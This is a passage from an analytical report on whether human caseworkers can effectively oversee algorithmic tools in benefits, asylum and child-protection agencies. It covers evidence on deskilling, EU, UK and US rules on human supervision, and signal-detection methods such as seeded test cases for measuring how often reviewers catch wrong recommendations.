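The study measured unaided performance both before and after the tool was introduced, which the casework studies did not. But it had no comparison group of clinics that never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without the software, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors with more patients may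 hurry, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

The patients also differed. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The result held after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain.

All the results come from 19 doctors, and a few of them account for much of the decline. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, and the men's decline could be chance. Rates also fell most at the clinics that started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high that autumn by chance.

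In the same study, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work it had already weakened. But the lower rate also makes explanations other than lost skill more plausible. Hurry or a harder mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without the software, with the software making up part of the loss.

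The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20 percent, which is almost exactly the same proportion as the main measure. The drop only narrowly missed statistical significance. This weakens the criticism, relayed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), that the lack of a significant decline would be odd if doctors had really lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same, although doctors found few of them in either period.

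Other medical research has not settled whether skill declines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the research inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no gain or loss in skill.

Even if the software did cause the decline, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had 28 years of experience on average, had used the software for about three months, and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. That would be a loss of scrutiny, which could happen much faster than a loss of skill.

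### Stopping after ten minutes of help

Experiments that withdraw AI help support the idea that effort can fall quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that had been given each answer and would supply it on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

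People who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of these problems, compared with 74 percent for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, 20 percent against 11 percent. Part of this gap is an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The chatbot group therefore kept 97 percent of its members and the other group only 74 percent, which left the chatbot group with more people who were bad at fractions.

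The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the chatbot. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, and the difference in skipped problems could have been due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65 percent of problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

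The participants had got used to easy answers, and some then made less effort in a task where their pay did not depend on being right. They would not have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The effect in the better trial was small, and nobody knows whether it would grow over years of use, stay the same or wear off by the next day.

### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

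Research on pilots covers much longer periods and suggests that automation weakens their thinking more than their manual control. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, as do Margondai and colleagues. The study found that pilots accustomed to automation kept their manual control fairly well but were worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

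Manual skill still benefits from practice. In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan also describe, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. A 1998 review of research on unused skills found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. That finding is worrying for casework, which is almost entirely cognitive, and agrees with Bainbridge's argument that working knowledge needs regular use.

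A study of accountants comes closer to a benefits office, because accountants are also office workers who apply rules to records. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a group who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost the system. They had gone without practice for longer than anyone in the other studies. However, the system had done those tasks for them, whereas a caseworker who reads a score and then decides the case still does much of the work herself.

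Tools don't always erode skills. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They leave open whether generative AI will be different, since it takes over reasoning and writing as well as arithmetic.

### Programmers who never learned the library

Pilots and accountants lost skills they had, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new one. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them knew. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just done.

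The group with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the group without it scored 67 percent. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), programmers who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. As with the fractions, people chose their own approach, so some of this difference may reflect who was keen to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and a programmer who went on using the library for a year might catch up.

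Shen and Tamkin worked at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, so they had no commercial reason to look for this result.

### Which parts of casework are at risk

The effect on effort probably carries over to casework most easily, because it doesn't depend on the subject or on any special skill. An official used to having a summary of every file will be tempted to skim when the software is down or can't handle a file. But the direct evidence is a small effect on paid volunteers and a disputed study of 19 doctors, and officials, unlike volunteers, have duties and supervisors.

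Whether caseworkers also lose skill should depend on which part of the job the tool takes over. The Douglas County teams reached a view before they opened the score, and the Allegheny workers at least gathered the facts first, so both kept practising much of the job. A Swedish adviser reads the tool's category first and then decides whether to disagree with it. Interview summaries could remove more practice than either scores or categories, because an asylum caseworker who relies on them no longer has to work out what matters in a 50-page transcript. Her closest parallel is the accountants, while the hotline workers are more like caseworkers who get a number only after gathering the facts.

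Caseworkers may also have less forecasting skill to lose than the word "deskilling" suggests. Swedish caseworkers chose whom to leave without a programme only slightly better than chance, and most casework provides too little feedback for anyone to become much better at forecasting. The Polish clinics with the lowest detection rates lost the least, perhaps for a similar reason. Caseworkers are better at noticing a decisive fact that the tool lacks, which they do by asking questions and reading files. Agencies should therefore worry most about tools that give caseworkers a reason to do less of either.

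### Staff turnover

The programmers are a better guide than the doctors to an agency whose staff leave quickly. At the Home Office, 42 percent of asylum caseworkers left in a single year. If that rate continued and everyone were equally likely to leave, 34 percent of the staff present when a tool was introduced would remain after two years and 7 percent after five, compared with 59 percent after five years at an annual turnover of 10 percent. The actual share at the Home Office would be higher than 7 percent, because those who left had typically been there for only about 11 months and long-serving staff are more likely to stay. But most caseworkers would still be recruits who had never done the job without the tool.

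In an agency with high turnover, whether new caseworkers learn to judge a case without summaries and scores soon matters more than whether veterans forget how. The evidence on the Allegheny recruits suggests that new caseworkers can learn this if they still have to gather the facts themselves, but the evidence on programmers suggests that they may not if they can leave the hard part of the work to the system. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high turnover to preserve the knowledge of experienced staff through training, though their study did not test whether such training works.

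If recruits fail to learn the work, the failure could go unnoticed for years. While veterans remain, they can answer recruits' questions, supervise them and take the complicated files, so the office's results may hold up even if the recruits could not manage alone. When the veterans leave, the agency loses their help and also an example of unaided work against which it could judge recruits.

If a recruit joined after the tool was introduced, the agency has no earlier measure of her skill. It has to compare her with recruits who learned the job without the tool, and there will be such recruits only if some offices adopt it later than others. The Home Office gave interview summaries to all of its asylum caseworkers in April 2026, so none of its new staff now learn to decide claims without them.

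## What legal requirements for human supervision achieve

The main EU and UK rules on human supervision do not explicitly require agencies to test whether their caseworkers can still judge cases after years of using a tool. The EU's AI Act will require overseers to be competent, but that duty does not apply yet. Other rules depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision, or on how much the decision relied on the software. This gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer, whether or not that reviewer is competent.

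| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for public systems already in use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's design must let overseers understand it, stay aware of automation bias and override it | Same dates |
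| AI Act, Article 4 | Agencies must support their staff in learning about AI | Now, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone | Since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement need safeguards | Since 5 February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies must train staff adequately, among other safeguards, when they use "high-impact" AI | Issued April 2025 |

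### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Articles 14 and 26 cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in benefits, policing, migration and asylum. The articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. A public agency already using a system when the rules start has until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the design first. Sweden's job-centre tool dates from 2020, so it could be ten years old before the Act requires anyone to give its overseers the necessary competence.

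The official wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers most of what the Swedish adviser needed to help the warehouse worker, including authority, which training cannot supply. Because overseers must *have* the competence, a lawyer could argue that the duty lasts as long as they do the job, and that someone whose skill has faded no longer qualifies. But the article doesn't set a standard of competence, a test or a date for checking again.

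Without a test, organisations may settle for paperwork. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is allowed to override a recommendation, but not whether that person would recognise a wrong one.

More detail may follow, because the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 as well. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had by then published one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

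The same amendment weakened Article 4, which concerns "AI literacy" and applies to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support learning and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU's stated reason was the burden on companies, especially small ones, but the change covers public agencies too. The amendment did not change the competence requirement in Article 26.

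*Article 14* concerns the system more than the person. The system's developer, or provider, must build it so that overseers can interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on the system too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises this approach because its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and because awareness is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't reduce a counsellor's caseload or abolish the committee she has to persuade. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so an overseer who is fully aware of the problem could still have it.

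### When a reviewer's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the article would not cover a decision with any human involvement. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and British guidance that Article 22 still covers a decision that a human has "rubber-stamped".

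The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since introduced a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

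According to Green, both the European and the British guidance warn that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. This would make the override rate a legal test of whether a reviewer was meaningfully involved, and it would be a bad test. Carin, the imaginary adviser who judges well but rarely overrides, would fail it, while Björn, whose choice of files to override is no better than random, would pass. An agency could also pass by telling staff to disagree more often.

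A very low rate is still a good reason to investigate. But the regulator would then need to find out what the reviewer read, how long she had and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed.

### Adding a reviewer to avoid stricter rules

These definitions give agencies a legal incentive to add a human reviewer, even if she catches no errors. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a permitted solely automated decision can usually give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The UK's new rules contain similar safeguards. If the agency adds a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful, those rights no longer apply, though the person may still have an ordinary appeal.

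The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this route in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a public agency's risk score, even though an official signs the decision. The ruling does not bind British courts.

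In the UK, the 2025 Act lets agencies fully automate many significant decisions if they offer the safeguards, so they have less to gain from a token reviewer. The limits are much tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, so the incentive to use a token reviewer is stronger there. Asylum claims usually depend on such information, so the reviewer's legal role matters most in the casework where we know least about whether reviewers notice errors.

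The United States provides the clearest example of the incentive. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Froude (2026), who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, reports in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security used this definition to exempt several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. According to Froude, the department justified the exemptions in its public inventory of AI systems by saying that staff did not fully rely on the output.

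That justification doesn't address whether the output is a principal basis for the decision. A decision can have more than one, so an output can qualify even if nobody relies on it *fully*. A recommendation can also matter a lot when a human decides. Releases from detention roughly halved when ICE, which is part of the department, stopped its detention tool from recommending them.

The inventory entry that Froude examines most closely is a weaker example of a human reviewer being used as an excuse, because it describes a modest role for the software and does not mention a human check. The entry covers border surveillance towers that detect moving objects, work out which are likely to be people and alert agents. The inventory lists the system as not high-impact on the grounds that it "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that the alerts determine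 where armed agents go, which seems right. An agent can look at the picture and dismiss a false alert, but nobody reviews the people the tower did not flag.

Froude also argues that people cannot review an AI system's output independently, because they can't unsee it. This goes too far, since varying the scores barely affected college admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study. An agency can measure whether an output is a principal basis for decisions, for example by hiding it in a random sample of cases. The department could have supported its classification with that kind of evidence.

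If a tool is exempt, the memorandum does not require the agency to assess its impact, give the people affected a right of appeal, provide a channel for public feedback or train staff adequately. An agency can therefore avoid the duty to train its human reviewers by citing those reviewers as the reason that the tool is not high-impact.

The AI Act has a similar gap. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption. A tool that summarises asylum interviews might qualify, since it arguably prepares a file without evaluating anyone. Article 26 would then not cover its overseers. The provider must document why it thinks the exemption applies, and the authorities can ask to see its reasoning. But the 2026 amendment reduced how much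 information the provider must enter in the EU's database.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, proposed laws and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they emphasise.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Stress that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions |
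| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The survey is not a representative sample, since ten of the 14 documents in the middle row concern American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and the Allegheny hotline, which Green included because they were controversial. It also predates the final AI Act. But it shows that the rules contained little about competence. Seven documents require meaningful input, but none defines it precisely. Green combined three elements from them. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

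He claims that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also claims that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because everyone assumes a human will catch the errors.

### Whether people can do what the policies expect

Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Much of the other evidence supports his conclusion, including the Californian chatbot experiment, the Swedish job-centre study and the London facial recognition trials.

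He also cites research finding that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may have detained more people because they accept less risk than the tool's designers. The racial gap is harder to defend, although judges also see case details that the score leaves out.

Helping overseers understand the algorithm does not seem to solve the problem either. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its mistakes. If this holds for officials, the "interpretation tools" that Article 14 mentions could make some overseers less effective.

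But Green's claim is too strong as a general statement about officials. The main counterexample is the Colorado teams that could see a risk score. Green acknowledges the evidence that Allegheny workers overrode many errors, but counters it with a study in which an algorithm's mistakes made experts' judgements worse. Both findings can hold, because officials can correct many wrong recommendations and still do worse on those cases than they would have with no recommendation.

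Green attributes the failures to what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". This explanation fits the Zurich students, who had only the information the model had, but not a social worker who has read an allegation missing from the tool's data. Legislators should therefore not assume that reviewers will catch errors, but an agency may be able to show that its own reviewers do.

### Whether a reviewer protects a faulty tool

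Green's other claim is harder to test, because nobody has compared governments with and without supervision rules to see which adopt worse tools. His evidence is a set of cases in which officials answered criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, although the chief and the companies that supplied the software had made the decisions that gave the detective an unreliable tool.

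The Home Office followed the same pattern when an MP asked about faulty asylum summaries, answering that caseworkers must read all the evidence. So did the Polish ministry, which habitually treated the absence of objections from counsellors as proof that its profiling worked.

Green's most detailed example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court worried about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any decision can't improve any, and so has no purpose.

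He is right about the court's treatment of Loomis's own sentence. But the wider idea that a score may inform a decision without determining it makes more sense than he allows, and the Colorado teams seem to have used their score this way. The Wisconsin court erred by assuming, without asking for evidence, that judges would use COMPAS the same way.

A tool with human reviewers can still eventually be abolished or cause a political crisis. Poland abolished its profiling system although counsellors could override it, and the Dutch government resigned over benefit fraud accusations although officials had checked the flagged claims by hand. But in both countries the harm went on for years first. These examples make Green's claim plausible, but they cannot show how many bad tools agencies would have rejected if they could not have promised human oversight.

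He adds that effective oversight would also be harmful if it made an unjust system, such as mass facial recognition, harder to oppose. Studies of overrides cannot settle that argument, because it depends on whether the system is unjust.

### What a reviewer can offer besides catching errors

There may be reasons to require human reviewers even if they catch very few errors. If an official has to sign a decision, someone is answerable for it and can be asked to explain it. A claimant can give the official information that no form has a box for. Many people also find it degrading to have a machine judge them, even if it judges accurately. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement, though he doubts that oversight policies provide it.

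This is a good defence of human decision-makers, but not of incompetent ones. When the warehouse worker explains that he can no longer lift anything, he gets a real hearing only if the adviser understands why that matters and is free to act on it. If she listens kindly but follows the system's output because she doesn't know enough to question it, he gets only the appearance of a hearing. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar illusion when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. They define oversight as effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

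Human involvement also does not guarantee that people can contest a decision. Polish counsellors could change a profile, but the unemployed person had no right of appeal. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, using the entry for Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. The entry describes the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure, so on paper the system has both a human decision-maker and a way to object.

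The researchers asked eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the system works in practice. Their maps revealed hazards that were not visible from the register, including that people might be unable to contest wrongful decisions. A study of eight people cannot show how often these hazards occur, but it suggests that auditors should ask the people who handle complaints, as well as read the agency's description, to find out whether supervision makes a tool accountable.

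The wrong person can also be held accountable. In Detroit, officers were disciplined quickly, but it took a lawsuit against the city to change the rules on line-ups and warrants. If a reviewer is named so that someone can be held responsible, the managers who set her caseload and chose her software should be held responsible too.

### The English duty to inquire

Under English public law, courts instead examine what the decision-maker did to inform herself. In the leading case, from 1976, the education secretary had ordered Tameside council to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools, on the ground that its refusal was unreasonable. The House of Lords ruled that he had no adequate basis for that conclusion. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

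This duty applies to the decision itself, whether or not a tool counts as high-risk or a reviewer's involvement as meaningful, so an agency can't escape it by naming a reviewer. If a caseworker refused the claim of the asylum seeker whose summary omitted her second detention, and did so without opening the transcript, a lawyer could argue that the Home Office had not taken reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts. English courts have long let ministers base decisions on civil servants' summaries, but a summary that leaves out a crucial fact can make the decision unlawful. A court could plausibly extend that reasoning to summaries by software.

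The duty has limits, though. Courts largely let officials decide how much to investigate, and generally intervene only if no reasonable decision-maker would have thought the inquiries sufficient. The claimant also has to suspect that something went wrong, find a lawyer and bring a case, which she is unlikely to do if she does not know that software summarised her interview.

The Tameside duty concerns whether a caseworker inquired properly, not how skilled they are. It protects mainly against complacency, since even an expert may breach it by skimming the file. It does less to prevent deskilling, because a caseworker who can no longer recognise an important fact can still read every page, and may have inquired properly even if they misunderstand the claim.

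### Asking for evidence before a tool goes live

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool, and the human oversight they plan for it, before they use it. An agency would first consider whether the use is acceptable at all, since he thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate the tool is. It would then weigh how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is.

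| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeating them with practitioners. The agency would adopt the tool only if the results suggested that staff could oversee it and that decisions would improve. Before adopting it, the agency would also have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this approval step on Cambridge,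 Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

This would be much better than a rule that only requires a competent person. Sweden's employment service would have had to show that advisers could improve on its tool. Before the Home Office stopped having specialists remove faulty summaries, it would have had to find out how many of them caseworkers notice.

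Laboratory tests would not be enough, however, because they leave out the caseload and the supervisor. The best evidence that staff and a tool work well together came from the Colorado trial, which took place in a working agency. A rule that demands proof before any use would, if read strictly, have prohibited that trial. A sensible version would let an agency introduce a tool for a limited group, with a comparison group, and expand its use only if the results were good.

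In *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make proposals specifically for public benefits. They agree with Green that an agency should first ask whether it should use an algorithm at all. But they state that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, and cite his paper in support, although he argues nearly the opposite.

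Their practical advice does not depend on that claim. Overseers should be able to change, suspend or end the use of a system, as well as correct single decisions. They should also have enough time to analyse a case, and agencies should create dedicated jobs for oversight. This advice conflicts with the usual reason for buying the software, which is to process more claims with less labour. If a summary saves 23 minutes and a proper check takes 20, the net saving is only three minutes.

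They also want people who receive benefits to have a say in whether an agency adopts a system, how it works and how staff oversee it. This is fair, and it could also give caseworkers some of the feedback they lack, because claimants often know when a decision rests on a wrong fact about their lives.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend ongoing training and support so that staff keep questioning the system, but they say it is unclear what the training should contain or which skills overseers need. They advise agencies to monitor whether their chosen approach works.

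## How to measure overseer competence over the years of a deployment

To monitor oversight, an agency needs to know how often its caseworkers override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. Airports have long measured something close to the first figure by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. A benefits or asylum office could do much the same by planting test cases among the real ones. But it would have to start before the tool arrives, and account for changes in its staff, clients and software over the years.

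### Two explanations for the same missed errors

Suppose an agency gives its caseworkers 600 seeded cases, 200 with a wrong recommendation and 400 with a right one. Sensitivity is, as before,

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where *H*, the *hit rate*, is the share of wrong recommendations they override and *F*, the *false-alarm rate*, is the share of right ones. A rate of 50 percent has a z of 0, 84 percent has a z of about 1, and 10 percent has a z of about −1.28.

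The theory assumes that every file raises some doubt in the caseworker's mind, and that she overrides the recommendation when her doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations usually raise more doubt than right ones. The difference between the average doubt raised by each, in standard deviations, is d′. If her threshold rises, *H* and *F* both fall and d′ stays the same.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 200) | Right recommendations overridden (of 400) | d′ |
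|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 140 (70%) | 40 (10%) | 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8 |
| Three years later, if *F* has not changed | 80 (40%) | 40 (10%) | −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.0 |
| Three years later, if *F* has fallen too | 80 (40%) | 6 (1.5%) | −0.25 + 2.17 = 1.9 |

Staff miss 120 errors in both later results. In the middle row, they have become worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, so the agency should look at their training, practice and reading time. In the bottom row, they distinguish them as well as before, so more training would not help, but they need much more doubt before they override one, perhaps because a supervisor has begun to question overrides.

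A lower d′ can mean that caseworkers have lost skill or that they have stopped reading files carefully, because either would make them miss the difference between good and bad recommendations. Separating the two explanations requires comparing results from tests that staff expect with results from tests that they do not.

### Why 20 wrong cases cannot judge one person

A short annual test is too noisy to determine which caseworkers need retraining. A caseworker who catches 70 percent of errors in the long run could easily catch from 10 to 18 on a test containing 20. In an office of 30 equally good caseworkers, one or two would catch 10 or fewer by chance.

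With 20 wrong cases and 40 right ones, a measured d′ of 1.8 has a margin of error of about 0.8, by the standard approximation that Gan and Gan use, so the true value could be as low as 1.0. If someone's true d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.0 between two such tests, the drop would be statistically significant only about three times in ten. With 200 wrong cases and 400 right ones, the margin shrinks to 0.25 and the same drop is easy to detect.

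Short tests also produce rates of zero, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half a case to the count and one to the total. Someone who overrides none of 40 correct recommendations then gets an *F* of 0.5/41, or 1.2 percent.

Airports have far more data on each person. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They asked how many images it takes for a screener's hit rate to be reliable, where a reliability of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Reaching 0.7 took between 93 and 189 images, depending on the half-year. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a result has consequences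 for the person, took 214 on average. If a test's reliability is *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*r* = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁).

On those figures, 20 images would have had a reliability of 0.2 to 0.33, so at least two-thirds of the variation would have been noise.

Few caseworkers will see 200 seeded errors in a year, so an agency should use the results to judge offices rather than individual caseworkers. Ten people who each review 20 wrong and 40 right cases provide the 200 and 400 in the example. The agency still has to account for each person's threshold. Anna and Carin, the imaginary advisers, are equally sensitive but override at very different rates. Pooling their files would give a d′ of 1.5, though each scores about 1.7 on her own.

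### Errors that vary in difficulty

The formula for d′ assumes that doubt varies as much among wrong recommendations as among right ones. This may well be false if some errors are glaring and others subtle. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 screeners inspect simulated bags, sometimes as they normally would and sometimes with instructions to reject bags more readily. Only the threshold should have moved, but d′ fell too. Another measure stayed constant:

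d*ₐ* = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(*H*) − *s* z(*F*)].

Here *s* is the spread of doubt among harmless bags divided by the spread among bags with a prohibited item. In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, *s* was about 0.5. When nobody has measured *s*, Sterchi and her colleagues advise using that value to calculate d*ₐ* alongside d′.

With *s* at 0.5, *dₐ* in the example is 1.5 at the start, 0.5 in the middle row and 1.1 in the bottom row. The staff who seemed only to have become more cautious would then have lost some sensitivity as well. If the threshold alone explained their lower hit rate, they would have overridden about one of the 400 right recommendations, rather than six.

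Casework might have a different *s*, but the errors surely vary in difficulty. A summary that gives the wrong nationality is easier to catch than one that omits a second detention. An agency can estimate its own *s* by asking staff how sure they are of each decision. Each level of confidence can serve as a threshold, so a single test gives several pairs of *H* and *F*.

### How readily people should override

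Someone who overrides less often may be acting sensibly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. Counting only the costs of mistakes, a caseworker should override when the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, where

β = (share of recommendations that are right / share that are wrong) × (cost of overriding a right one / cost of accepting a wrong one).

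In the seeded test, twice as many recommendations are right as wrong, so β is 2 if both mistakes are equally harmful. A person with a d′ of 1.8 using that threshold would override 70 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the right ones, as the staff did at the start. But if only 5 percent of recommendations in live work are wrong, β rises to 19, and the same person should override just 23 percent of the wrong ones. She should still override 70 percent of them only if accepting a wrong recommendation did at least 9.5 times as much harm as overriding a right one. That may be true of asylum claims, but it is less obviously true of places on a coaching programme.

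A test full of errors can greatly exaggerate how many errors people catch at work. Research on baggage screening also supports this, since people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Errors seeded in ordinary work should therefore be about as rare as real ones, or at least not much more common.

The best threshold also depends on the tool. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking as signal detection and finds that a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the AI is less accurate. An agency that buys a more accurate tool should expect fewer overrides and should not hold staff to the old rate. Redesigning the screen can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal such a shift. An agency would need to repeat its seeded test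 after each substantial change to the tool or the screen.

### A plan that starts before launch

| When | What the agency does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| In the year or two before launch | Tests staff unaided, including recruits after 6 and 12 months in the job | How well people judged cases before the tool |
| At launch | Gives offices the tool in random order | Which changes come from the tool, and which from new laws or clients |
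| Throughout each year | Mixes seeded cases into ordinary work, some with wrong recommendations | Whether staff catch errors when they are not expecting a test |
| Throughout each year | Hides the output on a random sample of live files until the caseworker has recorded a decision | How well people judge real cases, and how often the output changes their minds |
| Once a year | Holds an announced test on new files, with and without recommendations | Whether people still have the skill when they are trying |

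Caseworkers have no recommendation to override on unaided files, so the agency has to score their decisions directly. In child protection, *H* would be the share of dangerous homes that a team decides to investigate, and *F* would be the share of safe homes that it decides to investigate.

If staff score 1.8 on files with recommendations in the announced test and 1.0 on similar files in their ordinary work, they can catch errors but have stopped looking for them, or no longer have time to look. If both scores have fallen along with the unaided scores, staff have probably lost skill. This comparison is valid only if the files in each test are equally hard, so the agency should first try them out on people who will not take the test.

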